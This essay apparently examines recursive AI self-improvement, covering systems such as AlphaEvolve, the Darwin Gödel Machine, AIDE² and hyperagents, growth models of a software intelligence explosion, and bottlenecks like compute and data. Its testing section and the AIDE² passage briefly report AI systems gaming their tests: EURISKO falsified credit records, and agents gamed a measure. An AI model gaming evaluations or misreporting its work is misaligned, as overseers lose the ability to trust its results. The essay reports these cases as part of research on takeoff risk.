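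Testing avoids the need for proof but has its own weaknesses. Yampolskiy pointed out that a general-purpose system may improve in one area while getting worse in another, so no single score is enough to show whether a new version is better. A system can also cheat its tests. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), another Chinese overview, describes EURISKO, a self-modifying program from 1981 that learned to add false entries to its list of who had made each discovery. When a system improves itself repeatedly, a flaw like this can pass to every later version.

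Testing is expensive as well. In one set of experiments reported by 虎嗅网, testing the changes accounted for 75% to 94% of the total cost. If an AI could propose changes for free and testing costs stayed the same, the same budget would cover at most a third more rounds.

A seed may also need a minimum level of ability. Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that machines which build other machines have a "critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Machines below that size build successively simpler machines until the line dies out, while larger ones can build successively more complex machines.

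People of ordinary human ability already improve AI every year, so a system that matched a good research team at everything the team does, including running the experiments, could continue the work. This answers some critics' objection that self-improvement is circular because a system would need more than human ability to start it. It is harder to say how far below the research team's level a seed could start.

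### From proofs to experiments

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a seed that would rewrite itself only when it could prove that the rewrite would serve its goal better than leaving its program alone. The machine contains a formal description of its own program and its goal, and part of it searches for these proofs. It may replace any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

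The Gödel machine remains theoretical. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) explains that useful changes usually can't be proven beneficial in practice. For example, a tool for running tests seems certain to help an AI programmer, but it might confuse a model trained to use a different tool.

The systems people have built so far rely on trial and error. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini language models propose changes to a program and automated tests score the results. A database stores the programs and supplies starting points for later attempts. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also found a way to multiply certain 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, fewer than a method from 1969 needed.

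*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve improves other programs but not its own search procedure. It is still part of a larger loop, because it runs on Gemini models and has sped up their training. It made one component of that training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. If every round cut another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips.

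People still do much of the work when an AI system is used to design software. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design small programs that monitor a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap between a simple design and the best possible performance, but the researchers had to build a test environment, do a small run, work out why results on new data lagged behind, do a larger run and then fix new computing bottlenecks.

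The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. It starts with a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its program. The new version then takes a coding test and joins an archive if it can still edit code. Each later round starts from an agent in the archive, usually a high scorer or one with few descendants. Even weak agents have some chance of selection. This helped because the line that led to the best agent included two drops in score.

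Over 80 rounds, the system improved from solving 20% to 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent discovered sensible, ordinary techniques, such as editing particular lines instead of replacing a whole file, and making several attempts and choosing the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its early progress tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements, a modest but real form of recursion.

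The gains depended on a model that the system couldn't change. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved harness solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 19.0% for the original. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the evolved harness solved only 33%, compared with 23% for the original. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the best agent still fell short of the leading commercial systems.

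### The self-improving systems of 2026

Many systems now improve themselves in some sense. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a useful test for recursion, which is whether a change the system keeps affects how it produces the next one. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that few systems for robots and other agents with bodies pass this test.

AIDE², one of the strongest systems of 2026, consists of two loops (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a machine-learning program, on a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and past scores and proposes a rewrite of that code. The system keeps the rewrite only if the rewritten agent scores higher on data it can't see while it works.

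AIDE² ran for eight days without human help. It kept seven of the 99 rewrites it proposed, which raised the research agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside tests, including one on weather forecasting, which had not been part of the run. On a separate set of programming tasks, the share on which it gamed the measure fell from 55% to 32%, so it did not succeed by learning to cheat.

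However, the engineers' agent did all the rewriting in this run. The agents it improved had become better at research, but not necessarily at improving research agents. Srikanth and colleagues checked this with what they called an ignition test. They put the best agent from the first half of the run in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the engineers' agent over three runs each.

The improved agent's runs ended at an average of 0.780 and the engineers' agent's at 0.782. The improved agent got there in about 20 rounds instead of 40, but the results varied so much that the researchers called the test inconclusive, and further runs would have cost too much. The original run also ended close to 0.78. The frozen models might prevent higher results, though three runs per agent are too few to tell.

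In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further and let the improver rewrite itself. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does a task and another that proposes changes to the whole program. Its score at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from zero to 0.71. The first version scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the gain looks larger than it was. But when the researchers prevented the improver from changing itself, the typical score stayed at zero.

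The researchers then moved improvers that had developed on paper review and robot training to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the original improver typically made no progress, while the transferred ones raised the score from zero to 0.63. The transferred improvers had written themselves a log of past performance and a memory of what had worked. This looks like a small example of a system crossing von Neumann's threshold by itself.

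Little of the head start remained after 200 rounds in which the improvers could keep changing themselves. The transferred agents reached 0.64 and agents that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference small enough to be chance. Higher scores are harder to raise, which may hide some of the advantage. People also chose the models, tasks and scoring and held them fixed, and in the main experiments they did the same with the rule for choosing which agent to modify. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet established self-accelerating improvement.

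*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called ELITE, which reduces the cost of testing by designing each new agent through reasoning about code, without running the candidates on tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Pro, another software test, rose from 60.0% to 85.6% with the same underlying model, according to 虎嗅网. Checking candidates may therefore limit self-improvement less than the experiments with expensive tests suggest, at least where a program's quality can be judged from its code.

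AIDE², the hyperagents and ELITE all improved the harness. Changing how models learn is harder, and 虎嗅网 reports that most agents tested on AI4AI-Bench still don't modify the core learning algorithm. Wen (2026) reviewed the field in September in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them, but found no proof that such improvement reliably speeds up. Companies may have stronger unpublished systems.

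### Estimating an unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how much work a seed still needs, even to within a factor of a thousand, but it is still possible to reason about the odds. For illustration, if a seed requires between 10,000 and 100 million researcher-years in total, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the true figure (a log-uniform distribution), then each of the four steps has a 25% chance.

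Now suppose that researchers have spent 100,000 researcher-years without success. That eliminates the lowest step and leaves three equally likely ones. The next tenfold increase, to a million researcher-years, therefore has a one-in-three chance of being enough. The general formula is:

> chance of success = log(new total effort ÷ effort so far) ÷ log(top of range ÷ effort so far)

By this formula, merely doubling the effort so far has a 10% chance of success.

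A tenfold increase means another 900,000 researcher-years, which would take a field of 50,000 people 18 years. If AI systems did the work of a further 450,000 researchers, it would take less than two years. The chance of success by the end would still be one in three, but the average chance per year would rise from about 2% to about 20%.

AI labour would probably arrive gradually. If the total workforce started at 50,000 and doubled every year, it would supply the 900,000 researcher-years in just over four years. AI could therefore bring a seed much sooner even if the amount of work required stayed the same. This assumes that AI researchers are good substitutes for human ones and have enough computers for their experiments. If they spent most of their time waiting for chips, AI labour would save less time.

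The answer also depends heavily on the top of the range, which is mostly a guess:

| Most work a seed could need (researcher-years) | Chance that the next tenfold increase is enough |
|---|---|
| 1 million | certain |
| 10 million | 1 in 2 |
| 100 million | 1 in 3 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 5 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 7 |

The bottom of the range makes no difference once researchers have passed it. Starting the range at 100 researcher-years instead of 10,000 would give the same one-in-three chance. But if there were a 20% chance at the outset that no amount of work would be enough, the chance that the next tenfold increase in work would be enough would fall from one in three to one in four.

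The estimate also depends on how much past work is relevant, since much early AI research pursued methods that developers have since abandoned. If only 10,000 researcher-years were relevant to the current approach, another 900,000 would have a 49% chance of success instead of 33%, because they would amount to almost two tenfold increases in total relevant work.

Oddly, each failure in this calculation raises the estimated chance of success in the next tenfold step, from one in four to one in three, then one in two, and finally to certainty. This happens because the assumed range has a fixed top. In reality, repeated failure would also be a reason to think the top was too low.

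The calculation also treats every failure alike, whether researchers made no progress or built AIDE². A system that can improve its own harness is evidence that less work remains than before. How much less depends largely on whether a self-improving seed still needs a better harness or a better model, since a better model may require a long and expensive training run.

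## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

Once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, every improvement in their software lets the same chips do more research but also uses up one of the easier ideas. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate these opposing effects in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month on a fixed stock of chips. After enough papers, its software becomes twice as efficient, so the chips can run two copies of it.

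Suppose the first doubling in efficiency takes two papers and each later doubling takes three times as many as the one before. The single AI needs two months to write its two papers. Two copies then need three months to write six papers, and four copies need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the waits are 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. The total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are, so in theory the AI becomes infinitely efficient within that time.

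Self-improvement speeds up if each doubling of AI capability takes less than twice as much work as the last, and fades if it takes more. Eth and Davidson call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion because it needs no new chips.

### The Jones model

Economists had an equation for this contest long before anyone applied it to AI. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe how research drives technology in general. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it in this form:

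> dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. For AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, or how much useful work the system gets out of a given amount of computing.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for the fact that people working at the same time repeat some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. With λ at 0.6, it increases the speed by only about 52%.

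The other exponent, β (beta), sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. If β were zero, a constant workforce would improve technology by the same percentage every year. With β at 0.5, the same workforce achieves half its original percentage growth once technology is four times as good. So if β is above zero, growth fades when the number of human researchers is fixed. On this account, technology kept growing steadily through the twentieth century because the number of researchers grew too.

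AI could break this pattern by turning the technology into the workforce. If C is the computing power available for research, the amount of AI labour is L = C × A, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made the same move in 1985, as Ord notes. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

> dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

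Dividing both sides by A turns the left side into a percentage growth rate. With C constant, that rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down.

The same condition can be written as r = λ/β > 1, where r, the returns to software research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. r equals λ/β because, when a human workforce (L) grows at a steady rate, efficiency (A) settles into steady growth only when the extra researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. Economists can therefore estimate r from human research, before AI does any of the work.

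Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, while Eth and Davidson use it for the returns. The two quantities cross 1 at the same point but can differ elsewhere. For example, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the returns are 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3. Below, r means the returns.

### How long ten doublings take

In this model, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes three months.

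| β | r | Each doubling takes | First ten doublings | Next ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 19% less time than the last | 14 months | under 2 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% less | 22 months | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 7% more | 42 months | 84 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Even the fading loop in the bottom row gets there in three and a half years, which would be startlingly fast. At first, it also looks much like the loop in the row above, which is heading for an explosion. After a year, the fading loop has completed three doublings and the explosive one four, a difference that would be hard to detect with the usual margins of error in measuring efficiency. But the explosive loop completes its second ten doublings in 11 months, while the fading loop takes seven years.

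r determines whether the loop speeds up, and λ affects how sharply. If r is still 2 but no effort is duplicated (λ = 1, β = 0.5), each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, and the first ten take about ten months instead of 14.

In their examples, Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated effort and assume that efficiency first doubles in one month. With r at 0.7, the doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises 32-fold in 300 days even though progress slows. With r at 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

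They start with a doubling time of one month, although they estimate that human researchers have been doubling software efficiency about every six months, because the new workforce would be so large. Training a leading model takes far more computing than running it. In 2025, they estimated that the chips used to train one could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that this would rise to many millions within a few years. If those copies were as good as top researchers, the doubling time might drop to a month or two.

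This initial jump doesn't depend on r. A company could automate its research, see progress become several times faster, and then see it gradually slow down again. The jump could also be much smaller than you'd expect from the number of copies. If the first AI able to do the work needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

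### Estimates of r

The usual way to estimate r is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several kinds of software, most of them from the research group Epoch AI:

| Kind of software | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
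| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It comes from dividing the typical algorithm's efficiency gain of 28% a year by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7% a year, which gives about four. Eth and Davidson advise treating it with particular caution. They consider image recognition the most relevant to modern AI, and mention preliminary work by Epoch that put r for language models at least as high.

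They then adjusted for what the data leave out. Methods applied after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training and might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might raise it by another factor of two, since the measurements mostly cover doing old tasks with less computing. These adjustments brought their best guess for r to between 1 and 4.

They lowered it again, to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments. Each increase in scale also made new algorithms worth trying, and nobody had yet found the easy improvements to them. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would have to keep looking for improvements at the same scale.

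Whether r is above 1 therefore depends on three adjustments that are largely guesswork. Two raise r and one lowers it, and each is about as large as the difference between an r at which progress speeds up and one at which it fades. The underlying measurements are weak too. Counting researchers doesn't account for how good they are or how many work on anything relevant. Epoch's image-recognition figure measures the compute needed to train a system, while the simple model requires systems that take less compute to run.

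Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. The likely values lay on both sides of 1, with much of the probability above it. But Ho and Whitfill thought the available measures of research effort and its results were too poor to settle whether r is above 1, and called for experiments instead.

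r also changes over time. There must be a limit to what software can do on a given set of chips, and r must fall towards zero as AI approaches it. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human level. Humans are probably just the first beings on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. The first AI systems able to do AI research will also probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be room for them to learn more efficiently. If r is falling over time, automating AI research sooner makes an explosion more likely, because r will have had less time to drop below 1.

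### How large an explosion could be

The distance to the software limit determines how large an explosion would be. If the limit is twenty doublings away instead of ten, the final system is a thousand times more efficient. The ten extra doublings take less than two months in the top row of the table above and seven years in the bottom row.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ran many simulations with different values for the initial jump, the returns and the distance to the limit. They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress. These estimates fall between the view that little would happen and the view that AI would quickly progress beyond any comparison with humans.

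The estimate of the limit came from asking various people how far software could improve and having others review the answers. When a reader objected that the range was too narrow, one author agreed that the real uncertainty was much larger than the simulations allowed, and that they should have given more weight to really dramatic explosions. So by that author's own account, the 20% figure is probably too low.

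### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In July 2026, a group of nine economists and AI researchers tried to calculate whether the loop was already sustaining itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoided the disputed term in their title and asked when there would be "self-sustaining acceleration", in which growth speeds up even if nobody adds more people or chips. For software alone, they multiply three quantities and check whether the result is more than 1:

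- **The return to research.** This is the same as r. They set it at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of training algorithms had both been roughly tripling each year.
- **The effect of efficiency on ability.** They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points.
- **The effect of ability on research.** This is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index, and they had almost no direct evidence about it.

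With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if each doubling of efficiency doubles research effort. Those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

To see how close AI was to 15% per point, Cunningham and colleagues looked back to February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, models scored 16 points higher and Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.6, when it needs 1. Reaching 1 would have required a roughly tenfold gain, and the researchers thought even the fourfold figure was very likely too high.

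However, 9% is an average, and the recent figure could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the figure for those points would be 19%, which is over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The answer also changes with r. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic improvement ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. At tenfold, with research effort still tripling, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point, so the 9% would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than before, which would lower r if progress stayed the same. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a July note,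 METR, where two of the paper's nine authors work, called the calibration "very loose" and said that the group could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Feedback loops can also run through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips to train new models and run AI researchers. In the fuller version of the model, the strengths of the different loops add up. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, loops through the economy could supply the 0.4 needed to reach 1, although they would work more slowly because building chips takes time.

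Even a loop that passes the threshold may stay above it only for a while. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving just one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computing needed by 45%, and no amount of improvement to it can reduce the total by more than half. Some kinds of software are also near their maximum already. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", and think AI's uneven abilities make such spurts likely.

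An acceleration might also remain narrow. AI systems could improve rapidly at tasks with answers that a computer can check, including many of those needed to improve algorithms, while making ordinary progress at everything else. The loop would keep speeding up, but the effect on the wider economy might be small for some time. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across the board. They add that a narrow system might also happen to produce a general advance, such as a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would quickly spread the gains to other work.

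### Improvement comes in steps

The Jones model treats progress as a smooth flow in which every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. Real developers have to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions, and shows that it has a large effect on the mathematics.

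Solomonoff's model from 1985 is the simplest illustration. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years, a trend related to Moore's law. If AI researchers running on those computers kept the trend going, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's chip example:

> 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, the researchers would have gone round the loop infinitely many times and would be infinitely fast. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

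Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because building and testing new chips always takes at least that long.

| Time since the start | Speed in Solomonoff's model | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. Then one reaches infinity, while the other settles into exponential growth of 16-fold a year.

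If self-improvement happens in rounds of fixed length, making each improvement larger can't produce a singularity. Suppose a system starts at level 2 and each round gains the square of its current level. It goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite after any number of rounds. If the same rule applied continuously instead of in monthly rounds, the level would reach infinity after half a month.

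For a singularity, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner could complete infinitely many steps. If the rounds take 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on (12/n months for round n), each is shorter than the last, but the total grows without limit. The first hundred rounds take about five years and the first thousand about seven and a half. If the rounds instead take 12 months, 3 months, 1⅓ months and so on (12/n²), all the rounds together take less than 20 months.

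The condition on the gains is weak. Their sum must grow beyond any finite amount, but each gain can be smaller than the last, provided they don't shrink too quickly. In Ord's theorem, the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient, so meeting one by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other.

Training a new model takes months, which limits how short each round of self-improvement can be. Eth and Davidson suggested that AI companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for instance, a company could finish its next run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Repeating this often enough would bring training times close to zero, so they expected retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

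Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already very short, since an AI can rewrite its harness in seconds. But these loops improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and Ord expects their gains to run out unless the model changes too. In the AIDE² experiment, the models stayed frozen and different agents' rewrites all led to about the same score, which fits this expectation. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

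A minimum generation time matters well before growth approaches infinity. In the top row of the earlier table, where r is 2, the tenth doubling takes two weeks. If every round takes at least three months and brings one doubling, ten doublings take 30 months instead of 14, and the high returns don't speed up progress. To keep an average doubling time of two weeks, each three-month round would have to produce about six doublings. People outside the company would then see a few enormous jumps in ability rather than a fast, smooth rise, and would have less chance to learn from the systems in between.

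### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

In the Jones model, growth that is faster than exponential always leads to a singularity. With Ord's correction, it is quite normal for such growth to occur without a singularity. For example, if some measure of AI rises by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it reaches about 310 times its starting level after a year. Its growth rate keeps rising, but the measure never becomes infinite.

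Ord found that Ray Kurzweil, the futurist usually associated with the word "singularity", had argued for growth of this kind in 2003. Kurzweil thought it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Almost everyone who uses the models treats the infinity not literally but as a sign that something missing from the equation must take over before that date.

Ord sketches how a real explosion might go. AI progress starts out exponential, at a speed set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the time between generations of AI falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it eventually levels off as the AI nears a limit. That limit could be the best possible intelligence, the most that neural networks can do, or the most they can learn from the available training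 data. An explosion could therefore end well short of the all-knowing machine assumed in some discussions.

His argument is a good reason to distrust any forecast that gives a date for infinite intelligence, but not a reason to expect a slow takeoff. If AI research ran ten times as fast as before, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. In the version of Solomonoff's model with a three-month minimum, speed rises 16-fold in the fifth year alone.

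Ord's result also means that a period of rising or falling growth rates can't show whether a singularity is coming, because that depends on how the loop behaves all the way up. Measured returns above 1 are still some evidence for an explosion. Ord suggests also tracking how quickly generation times are falling, and perhaps requiring leading companies to report them.

### The choice of measure

The shape of the curve also depends on what A measures. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points every year improves linearly on this scale, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength multiply by about 1.8 each year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct, and no one has shown which kind of scale suits intelligence better.

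Switching between such scales can make faster-than-exponential growth look ordinary, but it can't hide a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale can hide one. Suppose the average time a system works before making a mistake goes from an hour to a day to a year and then becomes infinite. On a scale of reliability, the system has merely reached 100%, which means it makes no mistakes on the tasks in question, and those may be fairly easy.

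Ord gives a similar warning about METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on how long tasks take a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, however long the job, but it might still lack creativity or be slow to learn new things.

One limitation of the Jones model is that A measures efficiency, so an explosion in A produces more and more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But the extra computing may not be enough to do that in every area. Much recent progress has come from training on problems where a computer can check the answer. Where nothing can check it, even unlimited computing might not make today's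 kinds of AI better than people.

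## What could keep takeoff slow?

The simplest models of self-improvement treat research as pure thinking, so more AI researchers always means more research. Real AI research also takes chips, data, time and the cooperation of many people, and a shortage of any one of these could limit progress even if the others were plentiful. Some shortages might stop self-improvement from accelerating, while others would only delay it.

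### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and they usually have too few chips to test them all. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. How much this would slow progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one makes up for a shortage of the other. A taxi firm can't replace missing drivers with extra cars, so its σ is close to zero. A builder who can dig a trench with either ten labourers or one excavator has a high σ.

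The threshold is σ = 1. Below it, research has a ceiling that no number of researchers can raise. The table assumes, for illustration, that labour and compute start out equally important and that compute stays fixed.

| σ | Research done by 100 times as many researchers | Most that any number of researchers could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no increase | no increase |
| 0.5 | just under 2 times | 2 times |
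| 0.9 | 7 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 times | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Whitfill and Wu made a first estimate of σ for leading AI companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. A company that can easily substitute compute for people should respond by buying far more compute per employee, and σ measures the size of that response.

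Measured this way, σ was 2.58. But the largest models were growing too, and a test on a small model may reveal little about a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of experiments on nearly full-sized models. The price of these experiments had risen even faster than salaries, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as you'd expect if nothing could replace them. With this measure, σ was about zero. The first estimate implies that limited compute would hardly slow an explosion, while the second implies that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

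Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and pricing compute differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu also lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. The 2024 ratio is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

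Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, software alone can sustain an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances, in which case human researchers could have produced an explosion on their own. But the ceiling that a σ below 1 puts on research can be too high to matter for a long time. With σ at 0.89 and the table's other assumptions, research could still grow about 300-fold.

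AI researchers might also get more out of the same chips by designing experiments better. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand tests with the computing power that one takes now. But it would get that gain only once, so to keep overcoming the shortage, its researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller models.

The simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* already hold compute for experiments constant. But the model has no separate term for a shortage of experiments, so a shortage affects the results only through the values chosen for parameters such as r. If σ is near zero, those values are much too high.

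A lack of chips could also limit the gains from better algorithms, since many past improvements helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute at 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further does nothing without more chips. Companies may have found algorithms of this kind only because they were adding chips every year, so researchers with a fixed supply might find algorithms that help without more chips.

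If σ is well below 1, a shortage of compute would stop software progress from accelerating by itself, and its pace would depend on how quickly companies could add chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year.

### Steps that cannot be hurried

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up the work in 90 of them. If AI does that work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes ten. So if a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, the project can speed up at most tenfold. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) takes a version of this example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and argues that a single step that is hard to speed up is enough to slow self-improvement.

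The limit is higher if extra work on the automated steps can partly make up for the slow ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for this limit when AI does some research tasks and people do the rest. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the tasks, people can put all their time into the last tenth and do ten times as much of it. If no task can make up for another, the maximum speedup is again ten times. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum is 100 times.

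The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the remaining tenth, or whatever the fraction turns out to be, to be hard to automate. He thinks AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, which leaves people with the essential but hard-to-formalise work between those tasks. In programming, for example, he says AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but those companies release software only moderately faster, and it's unclear how much better off their users are.

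Even so, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year, which is hardly slow. The share of the work that AI can't speed up could also shrink. If the next AI took over half of that last tenth, the maximum speed-up would double to twentyfold. Slow steps limit research speed permanently only if AI never learns to do or avoid them. Training runs that take months may be among the hardest steps to avoid, and they set a minimum time between one generation of AI and the next.

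### Training data and practice

An AI could also run short of things to learn from. Practice material is easy to produce for chess, mathematics and much of programming, because a computer can check the results. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars have taken decades because safety limits how quickly they can learn on real roads. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor drew this comparison, which appears in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

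The former AI governance researcher Tom Reed told Transformer that a lack of data would slow even the automation of AI research. Much of the skill of running huge computer clusters or making chips exists only in people's heads. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, gathering enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to use them would fail. Delays like these could stretch a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, said that this work depends on scarce experts and that anyone who rushes it will "just produce slop".

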